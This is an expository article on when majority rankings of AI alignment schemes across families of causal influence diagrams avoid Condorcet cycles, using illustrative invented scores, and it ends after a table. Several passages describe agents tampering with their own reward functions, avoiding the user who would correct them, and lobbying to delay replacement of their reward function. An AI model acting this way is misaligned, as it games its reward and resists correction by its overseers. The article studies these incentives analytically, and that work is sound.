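# When majority rankings of alignment schemes are transitive across families of causal diagrams

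## Alignment schemes, causal diagrams and majority rankings

An alignment scheme is a way of training, rewarding or overseeing an AI system so that it does what its designers intend. Researchers have proposed many schemes, including reward modelling, in which an agent learns its reward from human feedback, and debate, in which two systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge. How well a scheme works can depend on circumstances that designers do not fully control, such as how long human feedback takes to arrive or how reliably an overseer catches misbehaviour.

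A designer who compares schemes under several such circumstances may get rankings that disagree. A simple way to combine them is majority rule, which places scheme A above scheme B if A beats B in more circumstances than B beats A. Its well-known defect is that it can put A above B, B above C and C above A, a cycle that leaves no scheme on top. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many rankings into one, have found conditions that rule out such cycles. The question here is when those conditions hold for rankings that come from causal influence diagrams, which show what an AI agent can affect, what it can observe and what its training rewards. No published work appears to have applied the conditions to families of such diagrams, so the examples that combine the two subjects use invented numbers and are only illustrative.

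### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of random variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to compare proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond utility nodes represent the quantities its training pushes it to maximise, and round chance nodes represent all other variables. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that one variable may causally affect another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

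The graph shows only which variables may depend on which. To make predictions, the modeller adds a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given the nodes that point into it. The agent supplies the policy, which maps what it observes at each decision to an action. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes. This treats the system as a maximiser, even though a trained system may run for years without receiving any reward. Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to predict behaviour, since such a system still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training.

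Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) used this notation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent.

### Two schemes and a control incentive

The 2019 comparison includes two diagrams that differ in only a few arrows but lead to very different behaviour. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to take the actions that bring it the most reward over time. The environment passes through states $S_1, S_2, S_3$, the agent takes actions $A_1, A_2$, and each state brings a reward $R_1, R_2, R_3$.

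In one diagram, the agent can modify its own reward function, because the function is a program running on a physical computer in the world the agent acts on. The diagram has nodes $\Theta_1, \Theta_2, \Theta_3$ for the reward function in force at each step, and the reward is $R_i = R(S_i; \Theta_i)$. An action can raise the next reward in two ways. The agent can improve the state of the world, as intended, through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, or it can change how the program scores that state, through the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$.

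The node $\Theta_2$ on that second route is a candidate for a control incentive, an incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises the agent's own utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave the idea an exact form. Take a decision $D$, a variable $X$ and total utility $U$. Imagine that $X$ takes the value it would have had under some alternative decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision governs everything else. If this changes expected utility under every optimal policy,

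$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D],$$

then the agent has a control incentive on $X$. (Here $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes when it decides.) They then proved a test that needs only the graph. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

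A graph "admits" an incentive if some choice of probabilities for that graph produces it. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but the presence of a path does not guarantee it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) read diagrams with several decisions in the same one-sided way in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

In the other diagram, the agent optimises its current reward function. It simulates the states that different policies would lead to and evaluates them all with that function. Each reward depends on $\Theta_1$, which no action can affect, and the diagram omits the arrows from $\Theta_2$ and $\Theta_3$ to the rewards.

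A path can still run through the agent's own later choices. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of agent. One takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is in force at the time. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ remains for this agent, and under some assumptions about the reward function, its only incentive along that path is to keep the function from changing. The other agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, so it has no such path.

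The same paper illustrates this with a small grid world. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also alter it directly by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary optimal agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The agent that protects its function avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores future changes does not avoid the user or step on those tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

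The same scheme can have more than one diagram. Everitt and colleagues point out in their comparison of frameworks that a modeller could merge $S_i$ and $\Theta_i$ into a single state node. The diagram would then no longer show the tampering route as a separate path. Anyone who compares schemes by their diagrams therefore has to draw them all at the same level of detail.

### How one parameter gives a family of diagrams

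We vary one parameter, such as the delay $d$ before feedback arrives or the strength $t$ of oversight. For each value of the parameter, every scheme under comparison has one diagram with its probabilities. A setting consists of a parameter value, its diagrams and the ranking that follows from them. For example, three schemes and five delays give fifteen diagrams and five settings.

Feedback delay changes the information links. Suppose the agent that takes its later reward function into account receives updates to that function one step late. At its second decision it sees $\Theta_1$ instead of $\Theta_2$, so the link $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ disappears. In an episode with only two decisions, this also removes the path through $\Theta_2$. A third decision would restore the path, because the update would arrive in time for $A_3$. So a change in delay can add or remove a control incentive, and whether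 it does depends on the length of the episode.

Published examples show the same sensitivity to single links. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school, and race affects which high school they attended. Cutting the link from high school to the prediction removes the predictor's incentive to respond to race. Friedl and colleagues give an example in which a link is added. In 1846, the astronomer Johann Galle used a telescope to observe Neptune, which astronomers could previously only infer, and they model this as a new link into his decision node.

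Changing the strength of oversight usually changes the probabilities in a causal diagram but not its arrows. Suppose that, in the scheme with a modifiable reward function, honest work earns the agent a reward of 4. Tampering earns 10 if it succeeds and nothing if an overseer reverses it, which happens with probability $t$. Tampering then earns $10(1-t)$ on average, so the optimal policy tampers whenever $t$ is below 0.6. The graph is the same at every $t$. Even at $t = 1$, where tampering never works, the arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$ can stay, because a variable's distribution need not depend on every variable with an arrow into it. The path test therefore gives the same result for every $t$, although the optimal policy switches from tampering to honest work at $t = 0.6$.

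Both kinds of change fit the existing formalism. Friedl and colleagues represent a shift in the environment as new conditional distributions on a fixed graph. In their example, when an AI weather reporter is reporting from a hotter country, the mean temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees but every arrow stays in place. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) includes a parameter in the definition of the model, as part of the distribution over the variables that have no causes inside the graph.

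### Why the designer needs a score

A family of diagrams does not by itself rank alignment schemes. The path test separates variables the agent might have reason to influence from those it cannot have reason to influence, but Everitt and colleagues concede that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives. The independent researcher Koen Holtman has also shown that a safer scheme need not have a visibly different diagram.

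In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. Its reward function favours petrol cars, but after the agent's sixth action people will replace the function with one that penalises petrol cars. The agent can divert a tenth of its output to lobbying, and each round of lobbying delays the replacement by $L$ steps. A baseline agent lobbies whenever $L$ is above zero, and when $L$ is 2 or more it delays the replacement beyond the end of the 25-step simulation. A second agent has a safety layer that acts when people replace the reward function. The layer adds to the agent's reward exactly the difference between what it could have expected under the old function and what it can expect under the new one. This agent therefore gains nothing by delaying the replacement, and it never lobbied at any of the eight values of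 $L$ tested.

Holtman's causal influence diagram for the agent with the safety layer "also perfectly models" the baseline agent. The compensating term in the reward function changes the values of a utility node but adds no arrow that would distinguish the two agents.

The gap between graph and behaviour is wider still in a variant of the simulation where people could also disable the factory's petrol equipment. There the agent with the safety layer did lobby when $L$ was from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at any of the lower or higher values Holtman tried. The following year, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduced a richer notation with two diagrams, one for the world the agent learns about and one for the world it plans in, and with functions written above the nodes. This notation shows more of a design, but establishing which of two designs does better still requires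 a calculation with those functions and a standard of success.

That standard is the designer's score. Let $\pi_{x,t}$ be an optimal policy for the agent under scheme $x$ at setting $t$, and let $W$ be whatever the designer cares about. The score of the scheme at that setting is

$$s_x(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{x,t}}[W].$$

The agent maximises its utility $U$, and the designer evaluates the result by $W$. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguishes observed reward, which the agent receives, from intended reward, which the correct reward function would have assigned to the same states. In the grid world, the ordinary agent maximises observed reward by collecting both rocks and diamonds, but each rock reduces its intended reward. In Holtman's factory, a natural score would be the number of lobbying steps, with fewer being better.

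The oversight example shows how scores produce a ranking. Suppose the designer's score is the value of the finished work, which is 4 when the agent does the job and 0 when it tampers. Suppose also that the version of current-reward optimisation that ignores future changes always does the job, but scores 3 at every $t$ because it is harder to train. When $t$ is below 0.6, this version ranks above the scheme with a modifiable reward function, 3 to 0. When $t$ is above 0.6, the modifiable scheme ranks higher, 4 to 3. At exactly 0.6, honest work and tampering are both optimal for the agent under the modifiable scheme, so the designer has to decide which to expect.

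### Majority rankings and cycles

Each setting's ranking counts as one vote on each pair of schemes. A profile is the list of these rankings, one for each setting included. The majority relation places scheme A above scheme B when A ranks above B in more settings than B ranks above A. If the number of settings is odd and there are no tied scores, the majority relation orders every pair.

The table gives invented scores for three schemes at three feedback delays.

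| Setting | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | 9 | 6 | 3 | A-B-C |
| $d = 1$ | 2 | 8 | 5 | B-C-A |
| $d = 2$ | 5 | 1 | 7 | C-A-B |

A beats B at delays 0 and 2, B beats C at delays 0 and 1, and C beats A at delays 1 and 2. Each setting has a coherent ranking, but the majority ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, each by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same three rankings.

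A designer who faces such a cycle can make any of the three schemes win by choosing the order of the comparisons. If the designer compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. Starting with B and C makes A win, and starting with A and C makes B win.

The cycle also depends on which settings the designer includes. If the designer adds two more short delays that both give A-B-C, then A beats B by four votes to one, B beats C by four to one and A beats C by three to two. The majority relation is now an ordinary ranking with A on top, although the schemes have not changed. Puppe and Slinko (2025), in *Condorcet Domains*, a monograph on sets of rankings that never lead to cycles, note that, in general, a cycle of this kind vanishes once one of the three rankings receives more than half the votes. A designer who finds no cycle in one sample of settings therefore cannot assume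 that the next sample will have none.

Cycles do occur when people rank AI systems by several standards. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the present question, though it does not use causal diagrams. Its voters are metrics and its candidates are language models. On a test of formal logic, accuracy ranked GPT-4 first, then Qwen1.5, then GPT-3.5. Speed ranked Qwen1.5 first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and length of output ranked GPT-3.5 first, then GPT-4, then Qwen1.5. These rankings have the same pattern as those in the table. The paper reports at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known benchmark. However, that count comes from a search for cycles, and across all the combinations of models and metrics in the main experiment, the majority relation was free of cycles about 94% of the time.

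Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two alternatives, any voting rule that turns every possible profile into a single coherent ranking, without cycles, must violate at least one of three other requirements. These are that the rule respects unanimous preferences, compares any two alternatives only by how the voters rank those two, and gives no single voter the power to decide every comparison.

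Ranking by average position, for instance, never produces a cycle, but the order of two candidates can depend on a third. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model, Llama-2, to a comparison of fifteen others reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5. Similarly, proposing a mediocre new alignment scheme could change which of two older schemes ranks higher.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that must handle every possible profile, so a rule that faces fewer profiles may escape it. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to this requirement in a related case, where moral values take the place of voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that a moral value, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives in only one way. A setting likewise allows only one ranking, which can be calculated once the designer has fixed the schemes, the score and the value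 of the parameter. A designer who knows enough about how the family behaves can therefore rule out many rankings in advance, and majority rule has to work only on those that remain.

A domain is the set of rankings that settings are allowed to have, regardless of how often each occurs. Some domains admit no Condorcet cycle, whichever settings the designer includes and however many there are. Three conditions from social choice theory bear on which families of causal diagrams have rankings that stay inside such a domain and so can never produce a cycle. Puppe and Slinko trace single-peakedness to Duncan Black's work in 1948, value restriction to Amartya Sen in 1966, and single crossing to Kevin Roberts in 1977.

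## Single-peaked rankings, which order the schemes

The economist Duncan Black studied committees that vote on motions two at a time. He wanted to find "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority", as Vlek (2009) quotes him in *Duncan Black*. Black knew that there might be no such motion. But many committees choose among values of a single quantity, such as the age at which children may leave school. A member whose ideal is 16 will normally prefer 17 to 18, and 15 to 14. Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of members all have rankings of this shape, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Kenneth Arrow found the result independently and published it in 1951, according to Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, dates the underlying idea at least to Francis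 Galton in 1907.

The members can disagree about which option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa bear wants it as hot as possible and Mama bear as cold as possible. Baby bear likes it warm, would accept hot and dislikes cold. Each bear likes the porridge less as its temperature moves away from that bear's ideal. Warm beats hot, warm beats cold, and hot beats cold, each by two votes to one.

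A single ranking that isn't single-peaked can make the majority ranking intransitive. Suppose Papa bear still likes hot porridge best but now prefers cold to warm. Then the bears prefer hot to cold, cold to warm and warm to hot, each by two votes to one.

The result applies to alignment schemes when schemes replace motions and settings replace committee members. The line then orders the schemes. The condition does not depend on the order of the settings, such as from weak to strong oversight or from short to long delay.

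### Three equivalent definitions

Suppose the schemes are arranged on a line, and call the top scheme in a setting's ranking its peak. The ranking is single-peaked on that line if schemes get worse as one moves away from the peak in either direction, meaning that scheme $y$ ranks above scheme $x$ whenever $y$ lies between the peak and $x$. A profile is single-peaked if all its rankings are single-peaked on the same line. Two schemes on opposite sides of a peak can rank in either order, and distances along the line have no meaning.

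Elkind and colleagues prove that this definition, which follows Black's, is equivalent to two others. The first, which is close to Arrow's version, forbids valleys, meaning that no setting ranks $b$ below both $a$ and $c$ if $b$ lies between them on the line. The second requires that, for every $k$, the top $k$ schemes in a ranking form an unbroken stretch of the line.

The proof goes round the three definitions in turn.

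1. Suppose a ranking is single-peaked but has a valley at $b$, between $a$ and $c$. Since $b$ is not the peak, the peak is to its left or its right. If it is to the left, $b$ lies between the peak and $c$, so $b$ must rank above $c$, which contradicts the valley. If it is to the right, $b$ must rank above $a$, with the same result.
2. Suppose there are no valleys but some group of top schemes has a gap. Then the group contains some $a$ and $c$ but not a scheme $b$ between them. So $b$ ranks below both, which is a valley.
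3. Suppose every group of top schemes is an interval, and $y$ lies between the peak and $x$. The group that runs from the peak down to $x$ contains both ends of this stretch, so it contains $y$. Hence $y$ ranks above $x$.

The valley version gives a quick way to rule out a line, because only the two schemes at the ends of a line can come last. In the feedback-delay example that produced a cycle, C came last at one delay, A at another and B at the third, so no line fits all three rankings.

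We can use the interval version to count the rankings a line allows. The bottom scheme must be at one of the line's two ends. Once it is removed, the next one up must be at an end of what remains, and so on until one scheme is left. With $m$ schemes there are $m-1$ of these two-way choices, so a line allows $2^{m-1}$ rankings, the count Puppe and Slinko report. For three schemes, this is four of the six possible rankings.

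### The median peak and the majority ranking

Black's median result applies to an odd number $n$ of settings whose rankings are all single-peaked on one line. If the settings are listed by the position of their peaks, from left to right, then the peak $c$ of the middle setting, number $(n+1)/2$, beats every other scheme.

The middle setting and all those after it on the list have their peaks at $c$ or further right. If a scheme $a$ is to the left of $c$, then for each of these settings $c$ is either the peak or lies between the peak and $a$, so $c$ ranks above $a$. There are at least $(n+1)/2$ of these settings, which is a majority. If $a$ is to the right of $c$, the middle setting and all those before it form a majority that ranks $c$ above $a$, by the same argument.

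The proof uses only the peaks, so a designer who knows that the family is single-peaked can find the winner from the best scheme at each setting, without ranking the others.

Removing $c$ from the line leaves the other schemes in the same order, and every setting's ranking of them is still single-peaked. The new median peak therefore beats all the other remaining schemes and comes second in the majority ranking. Repeating this step gives the rest of the ranking. Each scheme beats every scheme removed after it, so the majority relation is transitive.

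Elkind and colleagues give a second proof, which shows directly why a cycle is impossible. Suppose the majority relation formed a cycle among three schemes. Let $b$ be the scheme between the other two on the line. Each scheme in a cycle loses once, so $b$ loses to some scheme $a$, and $a$ loses to the remaining scheme $c$. More than half the settings rank $a$ above $b$, and more than half rank $c$ above $a$, so at least one setting does both. That setting ranks $c$ first, $a$ second and $b$ last, so it has a valley at $b$.

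The majority ranking need not match the ranking of any setting. Elkind and colleagues give the rankings A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A and C-B-A-D, all single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D. The peaks are A, B and C, so B wins. Without B the peaks are A, C and C, so C comes second. Without C they are A, D and A, so A comes third. The majority ranking is B-C-A-D, which none of the three settings has, although it is itself single-peaked on the same line. (Single-crossing families, by contrast, always have a median setting whose whole ranking wins.)

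### Three schemes under varying oversight

Three alignment schemes could be used to train the same system. Under question answering (Q), the system only answers questions, and training rewards accurate answers. Under short-horizon approval training (M), the system takes actions, and its only reward for each action is an overseer's approval of that action. Under long-horizon outcome training (R), its reward depends on the outcome of a long series of actions. In a causal influence diagram for R, many paths can run from an early action through later states of the world to the reward. The diagram for M has fewer such paths, because approval arrives before most of those states.

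The designer's score is benefit minus undetected harm. Let $b_x$ be the benefit of scheme $x$ and $h_x$ the harm it would do if nobody were watching. An overseer catches and prevents a share $t$ of the harm, with $t$ between 0 and 1, so

$$s_x(t) = b_x - (1-t)h_x.$$

Suppose the benefits of Q, M and R are 4, 7 and 10, and the harms are 0, 4 and 12. Then

$$s_Q(t) = 4, \qquad s_M(t) = 7 - 4(1-t) = 3 + 4t, \qquad s_R(t) = 10 - 12(1-t) = -2 + 12t.$$

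These numbers do not come from experiments on approval training. They also depend on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way at every $t$, unlike the earlier tampering agent, which switched to honest work once oversight was strong enough.

Without oversight, the ranking is Q-M-R. M overtakes Q when $3+4t = 4$, at $t = 0.25$. R overtakes Q when $-2+12t = 4$, at $t = 0.5$, and overtakes M when $-2+12t = 3+4t$, at $t = 0.625$. The table shows five settings.

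| Oversight $t$ | Score of Q | Score of M | Score of R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.4 | −0.8 | Q-M-R |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 1.6 | M-Q-R |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.8 | M-Q-R |
| 0.6 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.2 | M-R-Q |
| 0.9 | 4 | 6.6 | 8.8 | R-M-Q |

M beats both Q and R by four votes to one, and Q beats R by three to two, so the majority ranking is M-Q-R. The median result gives the same winner more quickly. In order along the line, the peaks are Q, M, M, M and R, and the middle one is M.

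The natural line is Q, M, R, ordered by how much each scheme relies on outcomes in the world. Q does not act on the world, M acts one approved step at a time, and R pursues distant results. The four rankings in the table are the four that are single-peaked on this line. The other two, Q-R-M and R-Q-M, are not, because they put the middle scheme, M, last.

M never comes last, because it scores below Q only when $t < 0.25$ and below R only when $t > 0.625$, and no $t$ satisfies both.

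This depends on the numbers, and in particular on diminishing returns to risk. The step from Q to M adds 3 to the benefit and 4 to the harm. The step from M to R adds another 3 to the benefit but 8 to the harm. The same reasoning covers any number of schemes with this kind of score. Arrange them in order of harm, and let $\Delta b$ and $\Delta h$ be the benefit and harm that one step along the line adds. The step changes the score by

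$$\Delta b - (1-t)\Delta h = \Delta h\left(\frac{\Delta b}{\Delta h} - (1-t)\right),$$

which is positive when the ratio $\Delta b/\Delta h$ is above $1-t$ and negative when it is below. If the ratio falls with every step, scores rise along the line up to some scheme and fall from there on. Every setting's ranking is then single-peaked, apart from possible ties. In the example the ratios are 0.75 and 0.375, so the peak moves from Q to M at $t = 0.25$ and from M to R at $t = 0.625$.

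### Ties

Two schemes can tie when the number of settings is even. Suppose the designer includes only $t = 0.3$ and $t = 0.9$, where the rankings are M-Q-R and R-M-Q. Q ties with R and R ties with M, but M beats Q at both settings, so a tie can't mean that two schemes are equally good. Black's guarantee of a coherent ranking therefore needs an odd number of settings.

Ties cannot bring back a Condorcet cycle. Fishburn proves that, for any number of single-peaked rankings, if $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, then $x$ beats $z$, so at least one scheme is unbeaten. When the number of settings is even, there are two middle peaks, and the unbeaten schemes are those two and everything between them on the line. With $t = 0.3$ and $t = 0.9$, the unbeaten schemes are M and R. With $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$, the two peaks are Q and R, so all three schemes are unbeaten, including M, which is best at neither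 setting.

For a committee with an even number of members, Black left the choice to the chair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another remedy, from the economist Hervé Moulin, which adds a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line. The number of voters is then odd, so the earlier proofs apply. But the choice of phantom can decide the result. With $t = 0.3$ and $t = 0.9$, M wins if the phantom's ranking is Q-M-R, and R wins if it is R-M-Q. A designer who uses this remedy should fix the phantom before calculating any scores, because choosing it afterwards amounts to choosing the winner.

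Two schemes can also have the same score in a single setting, as Q and M do at $t = 0.25$. Fishburn's definition of single-peakedness allows ties at the top of a ranking and ties between schemes on opposite sides of the peak. All three ties in the oversight example are of these kinds. Fishburn shows that if the number of settings is odd and no three schemes tie in any setting, the majority relation is still a coherent ranking, though it may contain ties.

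### Schemes that may have no common line

School-leaving ages come in a natural order, but alignment schemes may not, because debate, reward modelling and question answering are not larger and smaller amounts of one thing. Vlek raises the same doubt about elections, asking whether Black's theorem carries over from motions to candidates. According to a conference abstract published by the American Economic Association, Black noted that single-peakedness becomes less likely as the number of motions grows. For a given ordering of the schemes along a line, 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four schemes are single-peaked, but only 512 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings of ten are.

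The evidence from human voters is mixed. *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited* (Puppe, 2017) cites work suggesting that repeated interaction and deliberation can push preferences towards single-peakedness, but also cites doubts about whether this holds where compromise is hard to reach.

For a family of causal diagrams, though, the designer does not have to guess. The theorem requires only that a line exist, not that it measure anything or that anyone thought of it beforehand. Once the designer has the rankings, a computer can look for a line, and Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this in time proportional to the size of the profile. With three schemes, it is easy to do by hand. In the oversight example, the designer can find the line without a theory about reliance on outcomes. Only R and Q ever come last, so they must be the ends, with M between them.

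A line found this way is certain to fit only the settings searched. Suppose the benefit of M were 5.5 instead of 7, so that its score is $1.5+4t$. At $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$ the rankings are still Q-M-R and R-M-Q, and M appears to belong in the middle. But at $t = 0.45$ the ranking is Q-R-M, because M now has too little benefit for the harm it adds. R, M and Q each come last in one of the three rankings, so no line fits them all. An argument about how the scores behave at every $t$, such as the one from diminishing returns, is therefore more useful than a line that a program has found in a sample.

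Even adding an inferior version of an existing scheme can rule out a common line. With the original numbers, if we add a scheme N that scores exactly one point less than M at every $t$, the ranking is Q-M-N-R at $t = 0.1$ and R-M-N-Q at $t = 0.9$. Q and R each come last once, so they must be the ends of any common line. The first ranking requires M to be next to Q, and the second requires M to be next to R. M cannot be next to both, because N also lies between Q and R.

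The majority relation is still transitive at the five settings in the table, where it ranks the schemes M-Q-N-R. M beats each of the others by at least four votes to one, Q beats N and R by three to two, and N beats R by the same margin. The proof that rules out cycles uses only three schemes at a time, and for any three of these four there is a line on which the rankings are single-peaked. The designer can also restore a common line by dropping N, which M beats at every setting. This does not affect the other comparisons, because majority rule compares each pair separately.

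Some families can avoid cycles only if they have a common line. Puppe proves that a domain that never produces a cycle with an odd number of voters must be single-peaked if it meets two further conditions: every option ranks first in at least one ranking, and the domain contains two exactly opposite rankings joined by a chain in which each step swaps two neighbouring options. The oversight example meets both conditions, because the ranking passes from Q-M-R through M-Q-R and M-R-Q to R-M-Q as $t$ rises, and each scheme is best for some values of $t$. The two variants without a common line never produce a cycle either, but neither meets both conditions. When the benefit of M is 5.5, M never ranks first. When N joins the original three, N never ranks first, and no two rankings are exactly opposite, because M ranks above N at every $t$.

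## Single-crossing rankings, which order the settings

In the two variants of the oversight example where the schemes have no common line, the settings still have a natural order, from weak oversight to strong. This order rules out cycles if the relative ranking of any two schemes reverses at most once along it.

The condition comes from the economics of taxation. Kevin Roberts considered voters who choose an income tax rate and whose preferences depend only on their income. Poorer voters gain more from redistribution, so if one voter prefers a higher rate to a lower one, every poorer voter does too. When voters are ordered by income, their preference between any two rates therefore switches at most once. Saporiti (2009) points out in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* that this doesn't restrict the shape of any single voter's ranking. A voter may prefer both a high rate and a low rate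 to one in between, which single-peakedness over tax rates would forbid.

Single crossing orders the settings, so the alignment schemes don't need an order of their own. Saporiti quotes the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who observe that the possible distributions of wealth in a society have no obvious order, although its members can be ordered from poorest to richest. Alignment schemes may have no obvious order either, but settings of oversight strength such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 do. When a family of diagrams has one parameter, the parameter's values order the settings, which makes single crossing the most direct of the three conditions to apply.

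Several economists developed versions of the condition. Roberts called his "hierarchical adherence". Grandmont (1978) used "intermediate" preferences in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*. Demange (2011), in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, traces that idea to Kemeny and Snell in 1962. Paul Rothstein introduced "order restriction" in 1990. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that the earlier conditions either imply a general single-crossing condition or are equivalent to it.

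### One reversal for each pair

Suppose the settings are arranged in a line. Their profile is single-crossing on that line if, for every two schemes $x$ and $y$, the settings that rank $x$ above $y$ are all on one side of those that rank $y$ above $x$. The order of each pair of schemes then reverses at most once along the line, though different pairs may reverse at different points.

Grandmont's idea of intermediate rankings leads to the same condition. A ranking is intermediate between two others if it orders every pair the way they do whenever they agree. If each setting's ranking is intermediate between those of any earlier setting and any later one, then no pair of schemes can reverse and later reverse back, because a setting in between would disagree with an earlier and a later setting that agree about that pair.

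In the original oversight example, each of the three pairs reverses exactly once as $t$ rises, so the profile is single-crossing.

Each score has the form $b_x - (1-t)h_x$, which is linear in $t$ whatever the benefits and harms, and two different straight lines meet at most once. Any number of schemes with scores of this form therefore give a single-crossing profile, apart from possible ties. Unlike single-peakedness, single crossing needs no argument from diminishing returns and still holds when the inferior scheme N is added.

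The condition also means that each scheme is best over at most one unbroken range of $t$. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022) call this pattern "interval choice". They define single crossing without assuming any order on the options, and show that it is necessary and sufficient for interval choice.

Single crossing allows few rankings. Each time the ranking changes along the line, at least one pair reverses, and no pair can do so twice. With $m$ schemes there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so there can be at most

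$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} + 1$$

different rankings. For three schemes the limit is four, the same number as a single-peaked line allows. For ten schemes it is 46, compared with 512 for a single-peaked line. A designer who varies $t$ across a family of ten schemes and finds 47 different rankings knows that the family is not single-crossing.

Three settings are quick to test, because the middle setting can't rank a pair differently from both of the others. If it did, the order of that pair would reverse twice. In the feedback-delay example that produced a cycle, only delay 0 ranks A above C, only delay 1 ranks B above A, and only delay 2 ranks C above B. None of the three can be in the middle, so no order of the settings is single-crossing.

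The settings do not have to be arranged in order of the parameter $t$. If scheme A beats scheme B at short and long delays but loses at moderate ones, the designer can put the settings where A wins on the left and those where B wins on the right. With more schemes, the designer has less freedom. Elkind and colleagues prove that if the rankings in a single-crossing profile are all different, only one order of the settings and its reverse work. They also give a fast algorithm for finding it. However, if the order departs from the parameter, the designer cannot tell where an untested value of $t$ would belong.

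### The median setting has the majority ranking

If the number of settings is odd and their profile is single-crossing, the majority ranking is exactly the ranking of the median setting.

To see why, suppose there are $n = 2k-1$ settings in order, with setting $k$ in the middle, and setting $k$ ranks $x$ above $y$. The order of this pair reverses at most once, so all $k-1$ settings on at least one side of setting $k$ agree with it. Counting setting $k$ itself, at least $k$ settings rank $x$ above $y$, which is more than half, so the majority does too. The same argument applies to every pair, so the majority relation matches the ranking of setting $k$ and therefore contains no cycle.

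Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, called a voter of this kind a representative voter. In the original oversight example, the median of the five settings is $t = 0.4$, and its ranking, M-Q-R, is the majority ranking. Adding N to the other three schemes changes the ranking at $t = 0.4$ to M-Q-N-R, which is also the majority ranking. A designer who is sure that a family is single-crossing can find the majority ranking by calculating scores only at the median setting.

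When rankings are only single-peaked, no setting need have the majority ranking. None does in the earlier profile of A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A and C-B-A-D, because the median setting changes as the designer removes each winner in turn.

This profile also shows that single-peakedness does not imply single crossing. Only the first setting ranks A above B, only the second ranks D above A, and only the third ranks C above B, so by the test for three settings, none of them can be in the middle. Such an example needs at least four schemes, because with three schemes on a line, the four single-peaked rankings can always be ordered so that each step reverses one pair, as in Q-M-R, M-Q-R, M-R-Q, R-M-Q.

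Puppe and Slinko proved in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* that if every odd-sized profile from a domain has a representative setting, the domain is either single-crossing or a special kind with exactly four rankings. One example of the special kind is A-B-C-D, A-B-D-C, B-A-C-D and B-A-D-C, where only the comparisons of A with B and C with D vary. In an odd-sized profile, the majorities on these two comparisons share at least one setting, and that setting has the majority ranking. The domain is not single-crossing, though, because the four rankings form a ring in which neighbours differ by one swap, and arranging them in a line reverses at least one comparison twice or more.

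Majority rule can avoid cycles without any representative setting, as the single-peaked profile shows. Puppe and Slinko add that even when a single-crossing domain is as large as it can be, other rankings can typically be added without creating a cycle. A family that fails the single-crossing test may therefore still have a transitive majority ranking.

### An oversight example with no line of schemes

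Suppose the benefit of short-horizon approval training is 5 instead of 7, so M scores $1+4t$. Q still scores 4, and R still scores $-2+12t$.

| Oversight $t$ | Score of Q | Score of M | Score of R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.4 | −0.8 | Q-M-R |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Q-M-R |
| 0.45 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | Q-R-M |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3.4 | 5.2 | R-Q-M |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4.6 | 8.8 | R-M-Q |

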